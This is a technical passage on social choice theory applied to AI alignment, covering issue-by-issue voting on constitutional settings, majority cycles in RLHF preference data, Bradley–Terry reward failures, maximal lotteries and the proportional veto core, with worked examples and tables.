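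The three principals who have no core under majority rule show how voting one issue at a time works. Their ideal points, written as (caution, deference), are (0, 0) for A, the company, (6, 0) for B, the regulator, and (0, 6) for C, the panel of users. In a vote on caution alone, the ideal values are 0, 6 and 0, so the median, 0, wins. On deference they are 0, 0 and 6, so 0 wins again, and the outcome is (0, 0).

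No vote to change a single dial can then pass, because A and C oppose any move on caution, and A and B oppose any move on deference. But B and C both prefer (3, 3) to (0, 0), so the settings stay at (0, 0) only because the rules forbid changing both dials in one motion.

Voting on one issue at a time can produce a result that a majority would replace with something else. This is a real weakness, but the procedure also has advantages. With Euclidean preferences, the order of the votes and the starting point don't affect the result. Feld and Grofman (1988) point out in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate* that the procedure also finds the overall majority winner whenever there is one. When there is none, they add, people probably won't notice that a majority would prefer something else, since the result won on every issue. High approval for each line of a constitution can likewise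 hide a majority's preference for a different constitution.

Choosing the median vote on each issue also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi recount in *Voting on multiple issues* (2019) that, with Euclidean preferences, every continuous rule that treats voters alike and gives them no reason to misreport their preferences takes the median along each of some set of axes, sometimes with a few fixed extra votes added. Averaging ratings, as in OpenAI's list of criteria, does give people a reason to exaggerate, because a participant who cares only a little about a criterion can raise its average by rating it 10.

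With three or more dials, separate votes can produce a result that everybody would agree to change. Suppose three principals want (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6), so that each cares about a principle that the other two want left out. Every median is 0, so the votes choose (0, 0, 0), which is 6 units from each principal's ideal. At (2, 2, 2) each would be 4.90 units away. Gershkov and colleagues note that this can't happen with two dials and an odd number of voters.

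A voter's preference on one issue may also depend on the outcome of another. If the regulator wanted extra caution only when the system defers heavily to users, its vote on caution would depend on how it expected the vote on deference to turn out. The order of the votes could then matter, and participants who see the statements in random order would have to guess the outcomes of the other votes.

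Proposals for updating these documents often take one issue at a time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for modifying individual elements of the text. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, recommend dividing a national AI constitution into sections so that each revision can target one section. This resembles the amendment rules that Shepsle studied. Where good-faith disagreement persists after discussion, they would mark the provision as contested and print the minority's wording beside the main one, which would at least record what separate votes had overruled.

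### Who frames the issues

Suppose B and C persuade the others to replace the two questions. The first new question is how much the system should hold back overall, measured by caution plus deference. The second is whether it should do so more through caution or through deference, measured by caution minus deference. On the first question, the ideal values are 0 for A and 6 for both B and C, so the median is 6. On the second, they are 0 for A, 6 for B and −6 for C, so the median is 0. Caution and deference are therefore equal and add up to 6, which gives (3, 3).

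Preferences and the voting rule are unchanged, and the new questions cover the same settings with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. If the ballot lists caution and deference separately, the company gets its ideal point because it is in the majority on both, with a different ally on each. A company that drafts its own consultation could produce this result unintentionally.

As the axes turn from 0 to 45 degrees, the outcome moves along a quarter-circle from (0, 0) to (3, 3). Between 45 and 90 degrees, it returns to (0, 0) along another quarter-circle.

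| Axes turned by | Outcome | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 30° | (2.60, 1.50) | 3.00 | 3.72 | 5.20 |
| 45° | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 75° | (0.40, 1.50) | 1.55 | 5.80 | 4.52 |

Voting on how to frame the questions brings the cycle back. A and B prefer the 30-degree questions to the 45-degree ones, A and C prefer 75 degrees to 30, and B and C prefer 45 degrees to 75. Feld and Grofman report that the set of possible outcomes is always cyclic for three voters and conjecture that the same is true for any number of voters.

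They also show that framing can move the outcome only so far. If the axes are at right angles, the outcome lies within √*m* yolk radii of the yolk's centre, where *m* is the number of dimensions. For A, B and C that limit is 2.49 units. The company's favourite framing leads to (0, 0), which is exactly that far out, so no other framing with right-angled axes could put the outcome further from the centre. In a large and well-centred electorate the yolk is tiny, so framing hardly matters. It matters most in small groups and where opinion is divided into camps that keep the yolk large.

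Until 1974, Congress voted on spending requests one by one, and the total emerged at the end. It then switched to voting on the total first and the division afterwards. Gershkov and colleagues treat this change as a 45-degree rotation of the axes and ask when such rotations leave voters better off. In their model, each voter's loss is the squared distance from their ideal point, so the average of the ideal points is the best possible outcome. Choosing the median on each issue produces at most twice the loss of that outcome, whichever set of issues is used.

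For A, B and C, the total loss is 48 at the average, (2, 2). Voting on the turned axes gives (3, 3), with a loss of 54, which is much better than the 72 at (0, 0). In very large electorates, if people's ideal values on two issues are independent draws from the same log-concave distribution, voting on the sum and the difference achieves at least 88 per cent of the best possible welfare. Gershkov and colleagues therefore think that designers should choose the questions deliberately, though whoever chooses them could also use that choice for some other purpose.

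All the public exercises involved choices of this kind. Anthropic and its partner wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, moderated those that participants added, and set the cut-off. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the Swiss developers wrote every article. Beltoft and colleagues concede that designing a participation procedure involves value judgements that no democratic process has authorised.

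Instead of holding a vote on each issue, a developer could let people choose between complete constitutions. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used both approaches, with 51 people comparing two whole constitutions and 50 others rating single principles. One of two constitutions must win if the number of voters is odd and they all have a preference, but adding a third constitution means majorities can cycle again.

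### How many dimensions the disagreement has

A constitution with 75 principles doesn't necessarily produce disagreement in 75 dimensions, because the number of dimensions depends on how many independent ways people's ideals differ. If everyone's ideal points lay on one straight line through the 75-dimensional space, the median voter's ideal point would beat every other point, just as it does in one dimension.

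The public exercises are weak evidence, but they suggest that opinions may differ along only a few dimensions. Huang and colleagues found low polarisation, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement, and their two opinion groups could differ along a single dimension. A smaller exercise, the Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026), sorted 61 attendees into three groups from their votes on 20 statements. Those groups might differ along one dimension or two, and with two, majority rule can fail to produce a stable winner.

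Polis draws its map in two dimensions by default, so the map isn't evidence that opinion has only two dimensions. The exercises also played down disagreement. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd, and Anthropic's experiment discarded the statements that divided the groups. People who agree that an AI should be both helpful and harmless may still disagree strongly about what it should do when it can't be both.

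Factor analysis is a more direct test. It looks for a small number of underlying scores that could explain the correlations among many ratings. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) applied it to 30 measures on which people had rated language models and settled on four factors. A version with five planned factors failed because some factors were indistinguishable. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the maximum of 1.

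Using another method, *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports 15 largely independent dimensions along which responses differ, including conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and depth. But these dimensions describe responses, and if everyone wanted the same mixture of conciseness and depth, they would have nothing to vote about. The four factors are similarly limited because they describe how people rate existing models, not what they think a model's objectives should be. People who like a model may also rate it highly on everything, which would make the number of factors too low.

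Hitzig and colleagues scored responses on the full list of criteria, about 15 per prompt, and on the short list of four or fewer. Both scores matched the crowd's overall ordering on roughly three quarters of the pairs, but each predicted an individual's choice between two responses only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The wrong predictions could be due to noise, or to disagreement between people that one score can't capture.

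The table uses Greenberg's condition for a guaranteed core to show what each count would imply if people's ideal points really varied in that many dimensions.

| Dimensions | Where the number comes from | Quota must exceed | Votes needed out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all disagreement on one line | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | the Polis map | 66.7% | 7 |
| 4 | factors in ratings of models | 80% | 8 |
| 11 | articles of the Swiss charter | 91.7% | 9 |
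| 15 | differences between responses | 93.8% | 9 |
| 75 | principles in the public constitution | 98.7% | 9 |

Reducing 15 dimensions to four would make it possible to guarantee a stable choice on a council of nine without requiring unanimity. Simple majority rule loses that guarantee at two dimensions, so it would benefit only from a reduction to one dimension or very nearly one.

Voting works well enough in practice when disagreement is nearly one-dimensional. Suppose three principals want (0, 0), (6, 0.1) and (12, 0). Their core is empty, but their yolk has a radius of only 0.05. An agenda setter would need more than 100 votes to move the settings 12 units further from the yolk's centre. Voting one issue at a time would give an outcome within about 0.07 of that centre, whichever pair of perpendicular issues was used. So a developer should ask how large the second dimension of disagreement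 is compared with the first, since counting factors doesn't measure this.

The answer could change as AI becomes a bigger political issue. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray, 2023) models elections in which voters share a common interest, and finds that the only stable outcome is for candidates to bundle logically related issues consistently. This could explain why disputes over many issues so often reduce to left against right. If parties began to campaign on packages of AI principles, opinion might line up in the same way. Majority voting would then be more stable, but a voter who wanted strict privacy from one package and few refusals from the other could not vote for that combination.

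## Majority comparisons of a model's responses

Developers usually consult people by asking them to compare a model's responses, not to vote on its principles. They show a labeller two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use many such answers to fit a reward model, which gives every response *y* a score *r*(*y*). Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a labeller prefers *y* to *z* is

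exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*z*))),

so a lead of 0.69 means odds of two to one. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Each comparison works like a vote between two responses, and the reward model turns these votes into a ranking of everything the language model could write. By the theorem for finite menus, guaranteeing a stable choice among just 1,000 responses would require a quota above 99.9 per cent, and a language model could write far more responses than that. The features a reward model uses to describe responses, often hundreds or thousands of them, serve as the dimensions. As in votes on objectives, cycles can't arise if responses differ in only one feature and every labeller wants either more or less of it, but two features and three labellers are enough for a cycle.

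### How often one response beats all the others

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how likely it is that *n* responses include a Condorcet winner. In their simplest model, each of *m* labellers independently ranks all the responses, and every ranking is equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A labeller fills the ranking from the top, and each remaining response has a chance of coming next in proportion to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

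*n*^(1 − *m*/⌈*m*/2⌉),

where ⌈*m*/2⌉ is *m*/2 rounded up. This is 1/√*n* for three labellers and 1/*n* for any even number of them. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had proved the same rate for odd numbers of labellers under impartial culture.

A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose three labellers all place a response within the top fraction *u* of their rankings. The chance that at least two of them rank a particular rival above it is at most about 3*u*². The response is therefore likely to be unbeaten only if *n* × 3*u*² is around 1 or less, which makes *u* roughly 1/√*n*. The chance that three independent labellers all rank a given response that high is about *n*^(−3/2). Since any of the *n* responses could be the Condorcet winner, the chance that there is one is about *n* × *n*^(−3/2), or 1/√*n*.

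With three labellers, three responses and random rankings, some response beats each of the others 94 per cent of the time. This falls to about 68 per cent for ten responses, 26 per cent for 100 and 3 per cent for 10,000.

When no response beats all the others, majority comparisons rule out hardly any. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, prove that with a fixed odd number of labellers, the chance that a single majority cycle runs through every response tends to one as the number of responses, *n*, grows. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any response to any other, much as in McKelvey's theorem. It is far rarer for a smaller group of responses to form a cycle and beat all the rest. With three labellers, the chance that exactly three responses do this falls as *n*^(−3/2).

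These results depend on keeping the number of labellers fixed as the number of responses grows. If many labellers compared a fixed list of responses with unequal Luce weights, the majority would almost certainly prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, so there would be no cycles. Cycles in this model therefore come mostly from which labellers happen to be on a small panel.

The limits on the weights matter too. Suppose one response has a weight of 100 and every rival has a weight of 1, so that a labeller prefers it to any particular rival 99 per cent of the time. In a vote of three labellers, it beats all its rivals with a probability of about 78 per cent if there are 1,000 of them and 28 per cent if there are 10,000. Its chance goes to zero as the menu grows, but only because every added response is good enough to beat it occasionally. A real model can produce endless gibberish,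 which lengthens the menu but hardly affects a good answer's chance of winning. The relevant *n* is probably the number of responses of similar quality.

### Cycles in real comparisons

Impartial culture is close to a worst case for majority cycles. Sauermann cites a paper titled *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. Measured rates are lower but not negligible. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers rank four AI-generated images for each of 80 prompts, and repeated this for nine criteria such as typography and colour harmony. They also sampled sets of five raters and four options from older datasets.

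| Rankings | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| Random | 21% |
| Film ratings | 15% |
| Types of sushi | 11% |
| Photo-style AI images | 6% |
| Designers, lowest of nine criteria | 6% |
| Designers, highest of nine criteria | 15% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual noise added, and that the low rates rule out opposing factions. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a low rate of cycles is compatible with deep disagreement. If five designers belonged to two factions with opposite rankings, the larger faction's ranking would win every comparison, and there would be no cycles. The menu also has only four options, and a longer one would allow more cycles.

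Other evidence is harder to compare. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86 per cent of the elections in its collection had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities did. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six performance measures as voters that rank language models, and finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. However, a subject counts if any three of the measures produce a cycle among any three models, and the measures include running time and length of output, which often conflict with accuracy. The result therefore shows that searching all these combinations usually turns up a cycle, but not that cycles are common.

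Liu and colleagues assume that each labeller's own ranking is consistent. This may not hold when developers use AI judges, because a single judge's preferences can be cyclic even without disagreement between voters. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested single judges on answers to long-form questions and found cyclic preferences in 4.7 per cent of testable cases for GPT-4o and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5.

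### What a single score does to a cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, a score can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer response *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. To match these figures, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*, each by 0.69. This is impossible because the three differences would add up to 2.08, and differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair.

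Training rarely preserves an exact tie. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) simulated a population whose majorities cycled over red, green and blue, and trained a small language model on 2,048 of its comparisons to name a favourite colour. After standard RLHF, the model answered green almost every time, although two thirds of the population preferred blue to green. The population's preferences gave no reason to favour green over the other two colours, so the choice was an accident of training.

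The choice of pairs can also determine which response ranks first. If labellers never compare *c* with *a*, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the other two pairs perfectly. It then puts *a* first and predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer *a* to *c*, although two thirds prefer *c*. Leaving out a different pair would put *b* or *c* first. Whoever selects the comparisons therefore has the same power as an agenda setter who decides which option to leave until last. The selection could affect the ranking without anyone intending it. *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as longer or more controversial ones.

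The response with the highest score can lose a majority vote to another response, even when majority preferences don't cycle. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. Suppose two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each rival by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest score. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated this population, standard RLHF produced a model that answered red. With green removed from the options, it answered blue.

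This isn't obviously a mistake, since two of the five put blue last and nobody put red last. But a developer who thinks the reward model follows the majority will be wrong about what it does, and the outcome also depends on green, which nobody ranks first.

Some developers regard cycles as a defect in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes looking for inconsistent clusters of labels before training, then using Bradley–Terry scores as a smooth approximation to any cycles that remain. This makes sense if the cycles come from careless labelling, but it hides them if they come from real disagreement. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead represents each response by several numbers, and such a model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, but better predictions don't determine which response the language model should give.

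### Scores built from features

A reward model's features determine which cycles it can detect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the responses *a*, *b* and *c* in the cycle the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish *a* from *c*. Since *b* loses to one of them and beats the other by the same margin, the comparisons look like a tie. With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses, but then the comparisons form the full cycle.

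Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess error into two parts, one from information that its features leave out and one from cycles that no score can fit. Under mild conditions, adding features reduces the first part and raises a lower bound on the second. In their experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A sufficiently flexible scoring function could always ignore the extra features, so adding them can't worsen the best possible fit. Where the total rose, the increase must have come from how the experiments fitted the scores.

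Many theoretical results concern linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. A linear reward ranks responses by how far they lie in one direction. If three responses sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, it cannot put the middle one first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a general test. It takes the winner's features minus the loser's for every pair that the reward should rank correctly. A suitable linear reward exists unless some combination of these differences, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, equals zero.

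If the middle response beats both others, the differences are +1 and −1, which cancel. The differences always cancel around a cycle, because (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) = 0 whatever the features are. Without cycles, a linear reward can respect every majority if there are at most *d* + 1 responses for *d* features and the responses are in general position. With more responses, a linear reward may not be able to respect every majority.

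Nasipuri and colleagues remove cycles by dropping some majority preferences, but never a unanimous one. They then look for a linear reward that reverses few of the remaining pairs. They tested this on 500 questions from experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for group discussions. Five people had ranked four statements on each question. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.5 per cent of the pairs and 2.2 per cent of the unanimous ones. The new method reversed 1.4 per cent of the pairs and 0.4 per cent of the unanimous ones. These figures measure how well each reward fits its training comparisons, and the gap may be smaller on new statements.

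Reversing a unanimous preference violates Pareto optimality, the principle that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. A related principle, pairwise majority consistency, requires the scores to match the majority ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that training can violate both principles with only two features and three voters. Their construction resembles a case where two labellers care only about helpfulness and a third cares only about caution.

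| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| *c* | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
| *d* | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

All the labellers prefer *b* to *a*. On the other five pairs, they split two to one in favour of the more helpful response. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives both helpfulness and caution a weight of about −0.95, although no labeller dislikes either. Because *c* and *d* lose more on caution than they gain on helpfulness, negative weights on both features reproduce the two-to-one splits very closely. The fit's only ordering mistake is to score *a* above *b*, which adds almost nothing to the error because the two are nearly identical.

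The harm appears when the language model is optimized for high scores and can produce responses other than these four. A response with −1 on both features would score about 1.9, more than any of the four, although all three labellers prefer *a* and *b* to it.

More flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the result for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and a broad class of training losses. The result requires more responses as the degree rises, from four for a linear reward to 14 for a cubic one. Choosing the comparisons carefully helps more. If they cover every direction in the feature space evenly, and the two responses in every pair are the same distance apart, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though it can still violate majority consistency. Real comparison data are much less even, so this finding is more useful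 as a guide to collecting data than as a guarantee.

### Choosing at random

A model can avoid an arbitrary choice by giving different responses at random. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, in which they train a model to predict comparisons directly, without scores. They then look for the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the response that more people prefer wins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s.

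Let *M*(*x*, *y*) be the number of people who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that gives each response *x* the probability *p*(*x*) is maximal if, for every response *y*, the sum of *p*(*x*)*M*(*x*, *y*) over all *x* is at least zero, so no response beats the lottery on average.

With three people and a three-way cycle, every margin is 1. If the lottery gives each response a probability of one third, then *a* wins by 1 when the lottery draws *b*, loses by 1 when it draws *c*, and ties when it draws *a*. Its average margin is therefore zero, as it is for *b* and *c*. Any other lottery loses to some response. For example, if *a* had a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, *c* would win half the time and lose a quarter of the time.

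When the margins differ, each response in a three-way cycle has a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. If *a* beats *b* by 55 per cent to 45, *b* beats *c* by 60 to 40 and *c* beats *a* by 65 to 35, the probabilities are one third for *a*, one half for *b* and one sixth for *c*. The most likely response, *b*, loses narrowly to *a*.

In the colour experiment, a model that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained towards the maximal lottery answered with each colour about a third of the time. For the population of five, it answered blue whether or not green was an option.

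Liu and colleagues see such lotteries as a way to preserve minority views. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium settles on one response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner, and in their model a long menu is unlikely to have one. But if 51 per cent of people prefer one response to every other, the lottery picks it every time and the preferences of the other 49 per cent have no effect. A minority benefits only if the majorities cycle. Random answers also suit some prompts better than others. For example, a user who asks the same medical question twice might get conflicting advice.

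### Voting on lotteries

The maximal lottery's guarantee is about average margins between single responses, but people choosing between two lotteries would more naturally compare what they expect to get from each. Suppose three people rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, respectively. Each values a first choice at 1, a second choice at 0.5 and a third choice at 0. The table gives each person's expected value for four lotteries.

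| Lottery | Probabilities of *a*, *b*, *c* | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| L3 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The first and second people prefer L1 to the equal lottery, which is the maximal lottery, so it loses by two votes to one. The two lotteries tie on average margins because the third person's large loss offsets the others' smaller gains, but a majority vote does not account for the size of a loss. The second and third people prefer L2 to L1, the first and third prefer L3 to L2, and the first and second prefer L1 to L3.

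For any lottery, two of these people prefer some alternative, whatever value between 0 and 1 they give their second choice. The lotteries over three responses form a triangle, like the possible weights on three goals, so randomising turns a cycle over three responses into an empty core in two dimensions. With 1,000 responses, the space of lotteries has 999 dimensions.

This matters if principals can vote on the model's behaviour as a whole, meaning the probabilities it gives to all its possible responses, but not if people only compare single responses, as labellers do. If a three-member board adopted the equal lottery for a contested question, a member could propose at the next meeting that the model stop giving response *c*. Two members would vote for the motion, and the third, whose favourite is *c*, could block it only with a veto.

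## Voting over whole policies with the proportional veto core

On the three-member board, a veto would protect the member whose favourite response the other two want to drop, but that member could then block every other change too. A partial veto is a possible compromise. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies a rule that lets any group of principals reject a share of the system's possible policies equal to the group's share of the principals. Some policy always survives, however many dimensions there are, but which policies survive depends on how the shares are measured.

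### Policies as points in a convex set

Alamdari and colleagues model the system's environment as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The principals share the same process, but each has their own reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state. A principal's return from a policy is their long-run average reward per step.

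Alamdari and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state in the long run. Action probabilities are harder to work with because an action taken now affects which states come up later. A principal's return is the sum of the long-run frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. A policy whose frequencies are halfway between those of two others therefore gives every principal the average of the two returns.

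The frequencies can't be negative, they must sum to one, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, so the possible policies form a convex set with flat sides. The returns are linear too, so every principal has convex preferences and the theorem on quota rules applies. The theorem doesn't help much, because there are so many dimensions. In one of the paper's experiments, with 243 states and six actions, a policy has five free probabilities in each state, or 1,215 dimensions. With fewer than 1,217 principals, only unanimity would guarantee a nonempty core.

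### Adding up the rewards

Suppose there is one state and three actions, and each of three principals gets a reward of 1 for a different action and 0 for the other two. The frequencies are then the probabilities of the three actions. The policies form the same triangle as weights on three goals, and each principal's return is the probability of the action that rewards them.

A developer who adds up the three reward functions gets a total of 1 for every policy, so the total doesn't favour any of them. If principal 1's reward were 1.01 instead of 1, the total would be highest with all the probability on action 1, even though principal 1 would rank the policies exactly as before. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes which policies its owner prefers. A developer therefore can't infer the scale of people's rewards from their behaviour, even though that scale can determine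 which policy has the highest total.

The developer could rescale each principal's returns to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. Rescaling assumes that the gap between worst and best matters equally to everyone, and here it only brings back the tie.

Majority voting needs no scale, but it cycles. Suppose the policy is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Principals 1 and 3 prefer (2/3, 0, 1/3) to it, principals 2 and 3 prefer (0, 1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 0, 1/3), and principals 1 and 2 prefer (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (0, 1/3, 2/3). The core is empty because two principals can always gain at the third's expense. It was also empty for the three principals who voted on weights for helpfulness, caution and privacy.

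### The proportional veto core

Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981 for elections with a finite list of candidates. The version for policies measures volume instead of counting candidates. A group with a share *s* of the principals blocks a policy if there is a set of policies, making up more than 1 − *s* of the total volume, that every member prefers to it. The proportional veto core consists of the policies that no group blocks. The formal definition adds a small margin ε to the threshold. To block a policy, a group of 60 per cent of the principals must all prefer the same set of alternatives, making up more than 40 per cent of the volume. In the ordinary core, a winning coalition needs only one policy that all its members prefer.

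Let *x* be the probability that a policy gives to principal 1's action. The policies that raise *x* fill a smaller triangle with sides 1 − *x* times as long as the full triangle's, so they cover (1 − *x*)² of its area. Principal 1 can block a policy alone if the policies it prefers cover more than two thirds of the area, which happens when *x* is below 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.184.

To block a policy together, principals 1 and 2 must both prefer more than a third of all policies to it, measured by area. If the policy gives action 3 probability *z*, the policies they both prefer form a triangle with *z*² of the total area, so they block it when *z* is above 1/√3, or about 0.577. All three principals together never block a policy, because no other policy is better for everyone.

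The proportional veto core therefore contains exactly the policies that give each action a probability between about 0.184 and 0.577. These policies form a hexagon that covers 19 per cent of the triangle and is centred on equal probabilities. Principals 1 and 2 would both prefer (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to the centre, but they cannot block the centre because the policies they both prefer to it make up only a ninth of the triangle. Under a unanimity rule, the whole triangle would be stable.

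### Taking turns to veto

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* that the proportional veto core is never empty, and Alamdari and colleagues extend the argument to policies. The *n* principals take turns removing the policies they like least among those left, and each removes slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume. A little volume remains after the last turn, and every policy in it belongs to the core.

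To see why, suppose a group could block one of the remaining policies because all its members prefer every policy in some set *B* to it. Each member removed only policies they like no better than the ones that remained, so none of them removed anything in *B*. A group with a share *s* of the principals removed almost *s* of the volume, and *B* makes up more than 1 − *s*. The margin ε is larger than the amount by which the removed volume falls short of *s*, so *B* and the removed policies would together exceed the whole set, which is impossible.

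This argument depends only on volumes, so it works in any number of dimensions and does not require convex preferences. Chaudhury and colleagues could therefore apply it to neural networks that several organisations train together without pooling their data. The computation is easier when returns are linear, because each principal's veto is a single flat cut that a program can place by repeatedly estimating volumes.

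The order of the turns affects the result. If principals 1, 2 and 3 go in that order, the procedure ends near (0.184, 0.239, 0.577). The six possible orders lead to the six corners of the hexagon, and whoever goes last does best. Ianovski and Kondratev point out in *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) that Moulin's own procedure for picking a winner has the same defect. They later devised a version in which everyone removes options at the same time and at the same speed. In the triangle, this version leads to equal probabilities.

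### What individuals and groups can count on

With two actions, the proportional veto core gives each action a probability equal to the share of principals who want it. Suppose nine principals want action 1 and one wants action 2. A policy is then just the probability of action 1. The nine block any policy below 0.9, because they all prefer more than a tenth of the policies to it. The other principal blocks any policy above 0.9, so only 0.9 is left.

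Majority voting would give action 1 all the probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that a rule that always follows a majority winner can't guarantee each group even a small fraction of its proportional share, because with two responses it gives the minority's response no probability.

Chaudhury and colleagues show that the proportional veto core guarantees a single principal only a policy they like at least as much as 1/*n* of all policies. With ten principals, that is a tenth of all policies. Groups with similar preferences get a much stronger guarantee. If 70 per cent of the principals want the same thing, they get a policy in their top 30 per cent, whatever the others want.

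Alamdari and colleagues also study quantile fairness, which protects individuals more and groups less than the proportional veto core does. A policy is *q*-quantile fair if every principal likes it at least as well as a share *q* of all policies. They prove that a policy with *q* = 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, exists for any number of principals. The policy at the centre of mass meets this standard, by the same theorem of Grünbaum's that underlies the 64 per cent rule for large electorates. One can also search for the policy with the highest possible *q*. In the example of nine principals against one, that policy gives each action half the probability, regardless of how many principals are on each side.

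In the triangle, the general guarantee is 4/9. Alamdari and colleagues use an example in which each principal wants a different action to argue that this can't be improved. But 4/9 is the share of policies that each principal in the example prefers to equal probabilities, so equal probabilities beat the other 5/9. The guarantee still can't be improved, because equal probabilities beat exactly 4/9 of policies when each principal objects to a different action.

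The idea came from work on dividing indivisible goods. In *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues could guarantee only 1/(2*e*), assuming a conjecture in combinatorics. Alamdari and colleagues' bound of 1/*e* was twice as good and needed no conjecture. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran have since matched 1/*e* for goods in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026), still assuming the conjecture. Without it, they can guarantee a modified version of the benchmark.

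### An experiment with five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unvisited warehouse tends to go from normal to risky and then to an incident. Each principal cares about certain warehouses. Alamdari and colleagues deliberately gave the principals different reward scales, with penalties up to 40 times as large for some as for others. The researchers estimated volumes from half a million random policies.

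The table gives two measures of the principals' returns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is 0 when all returns are equal. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is low if anyone does very badly.

| Rule | Gini, five principals | Nash welfare, five principals | Gini, ten principals | Nash welfare, ten principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
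| Best return for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Most principals with a policy in their top 10% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count by volume | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The first two rules do badly because they compare rewards across principals. The highest total reward came from almost ignoring one principal. As expected, quantile fairness gave the most equal returns, since it raises the lowest rank. With ten principals, though, the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare.

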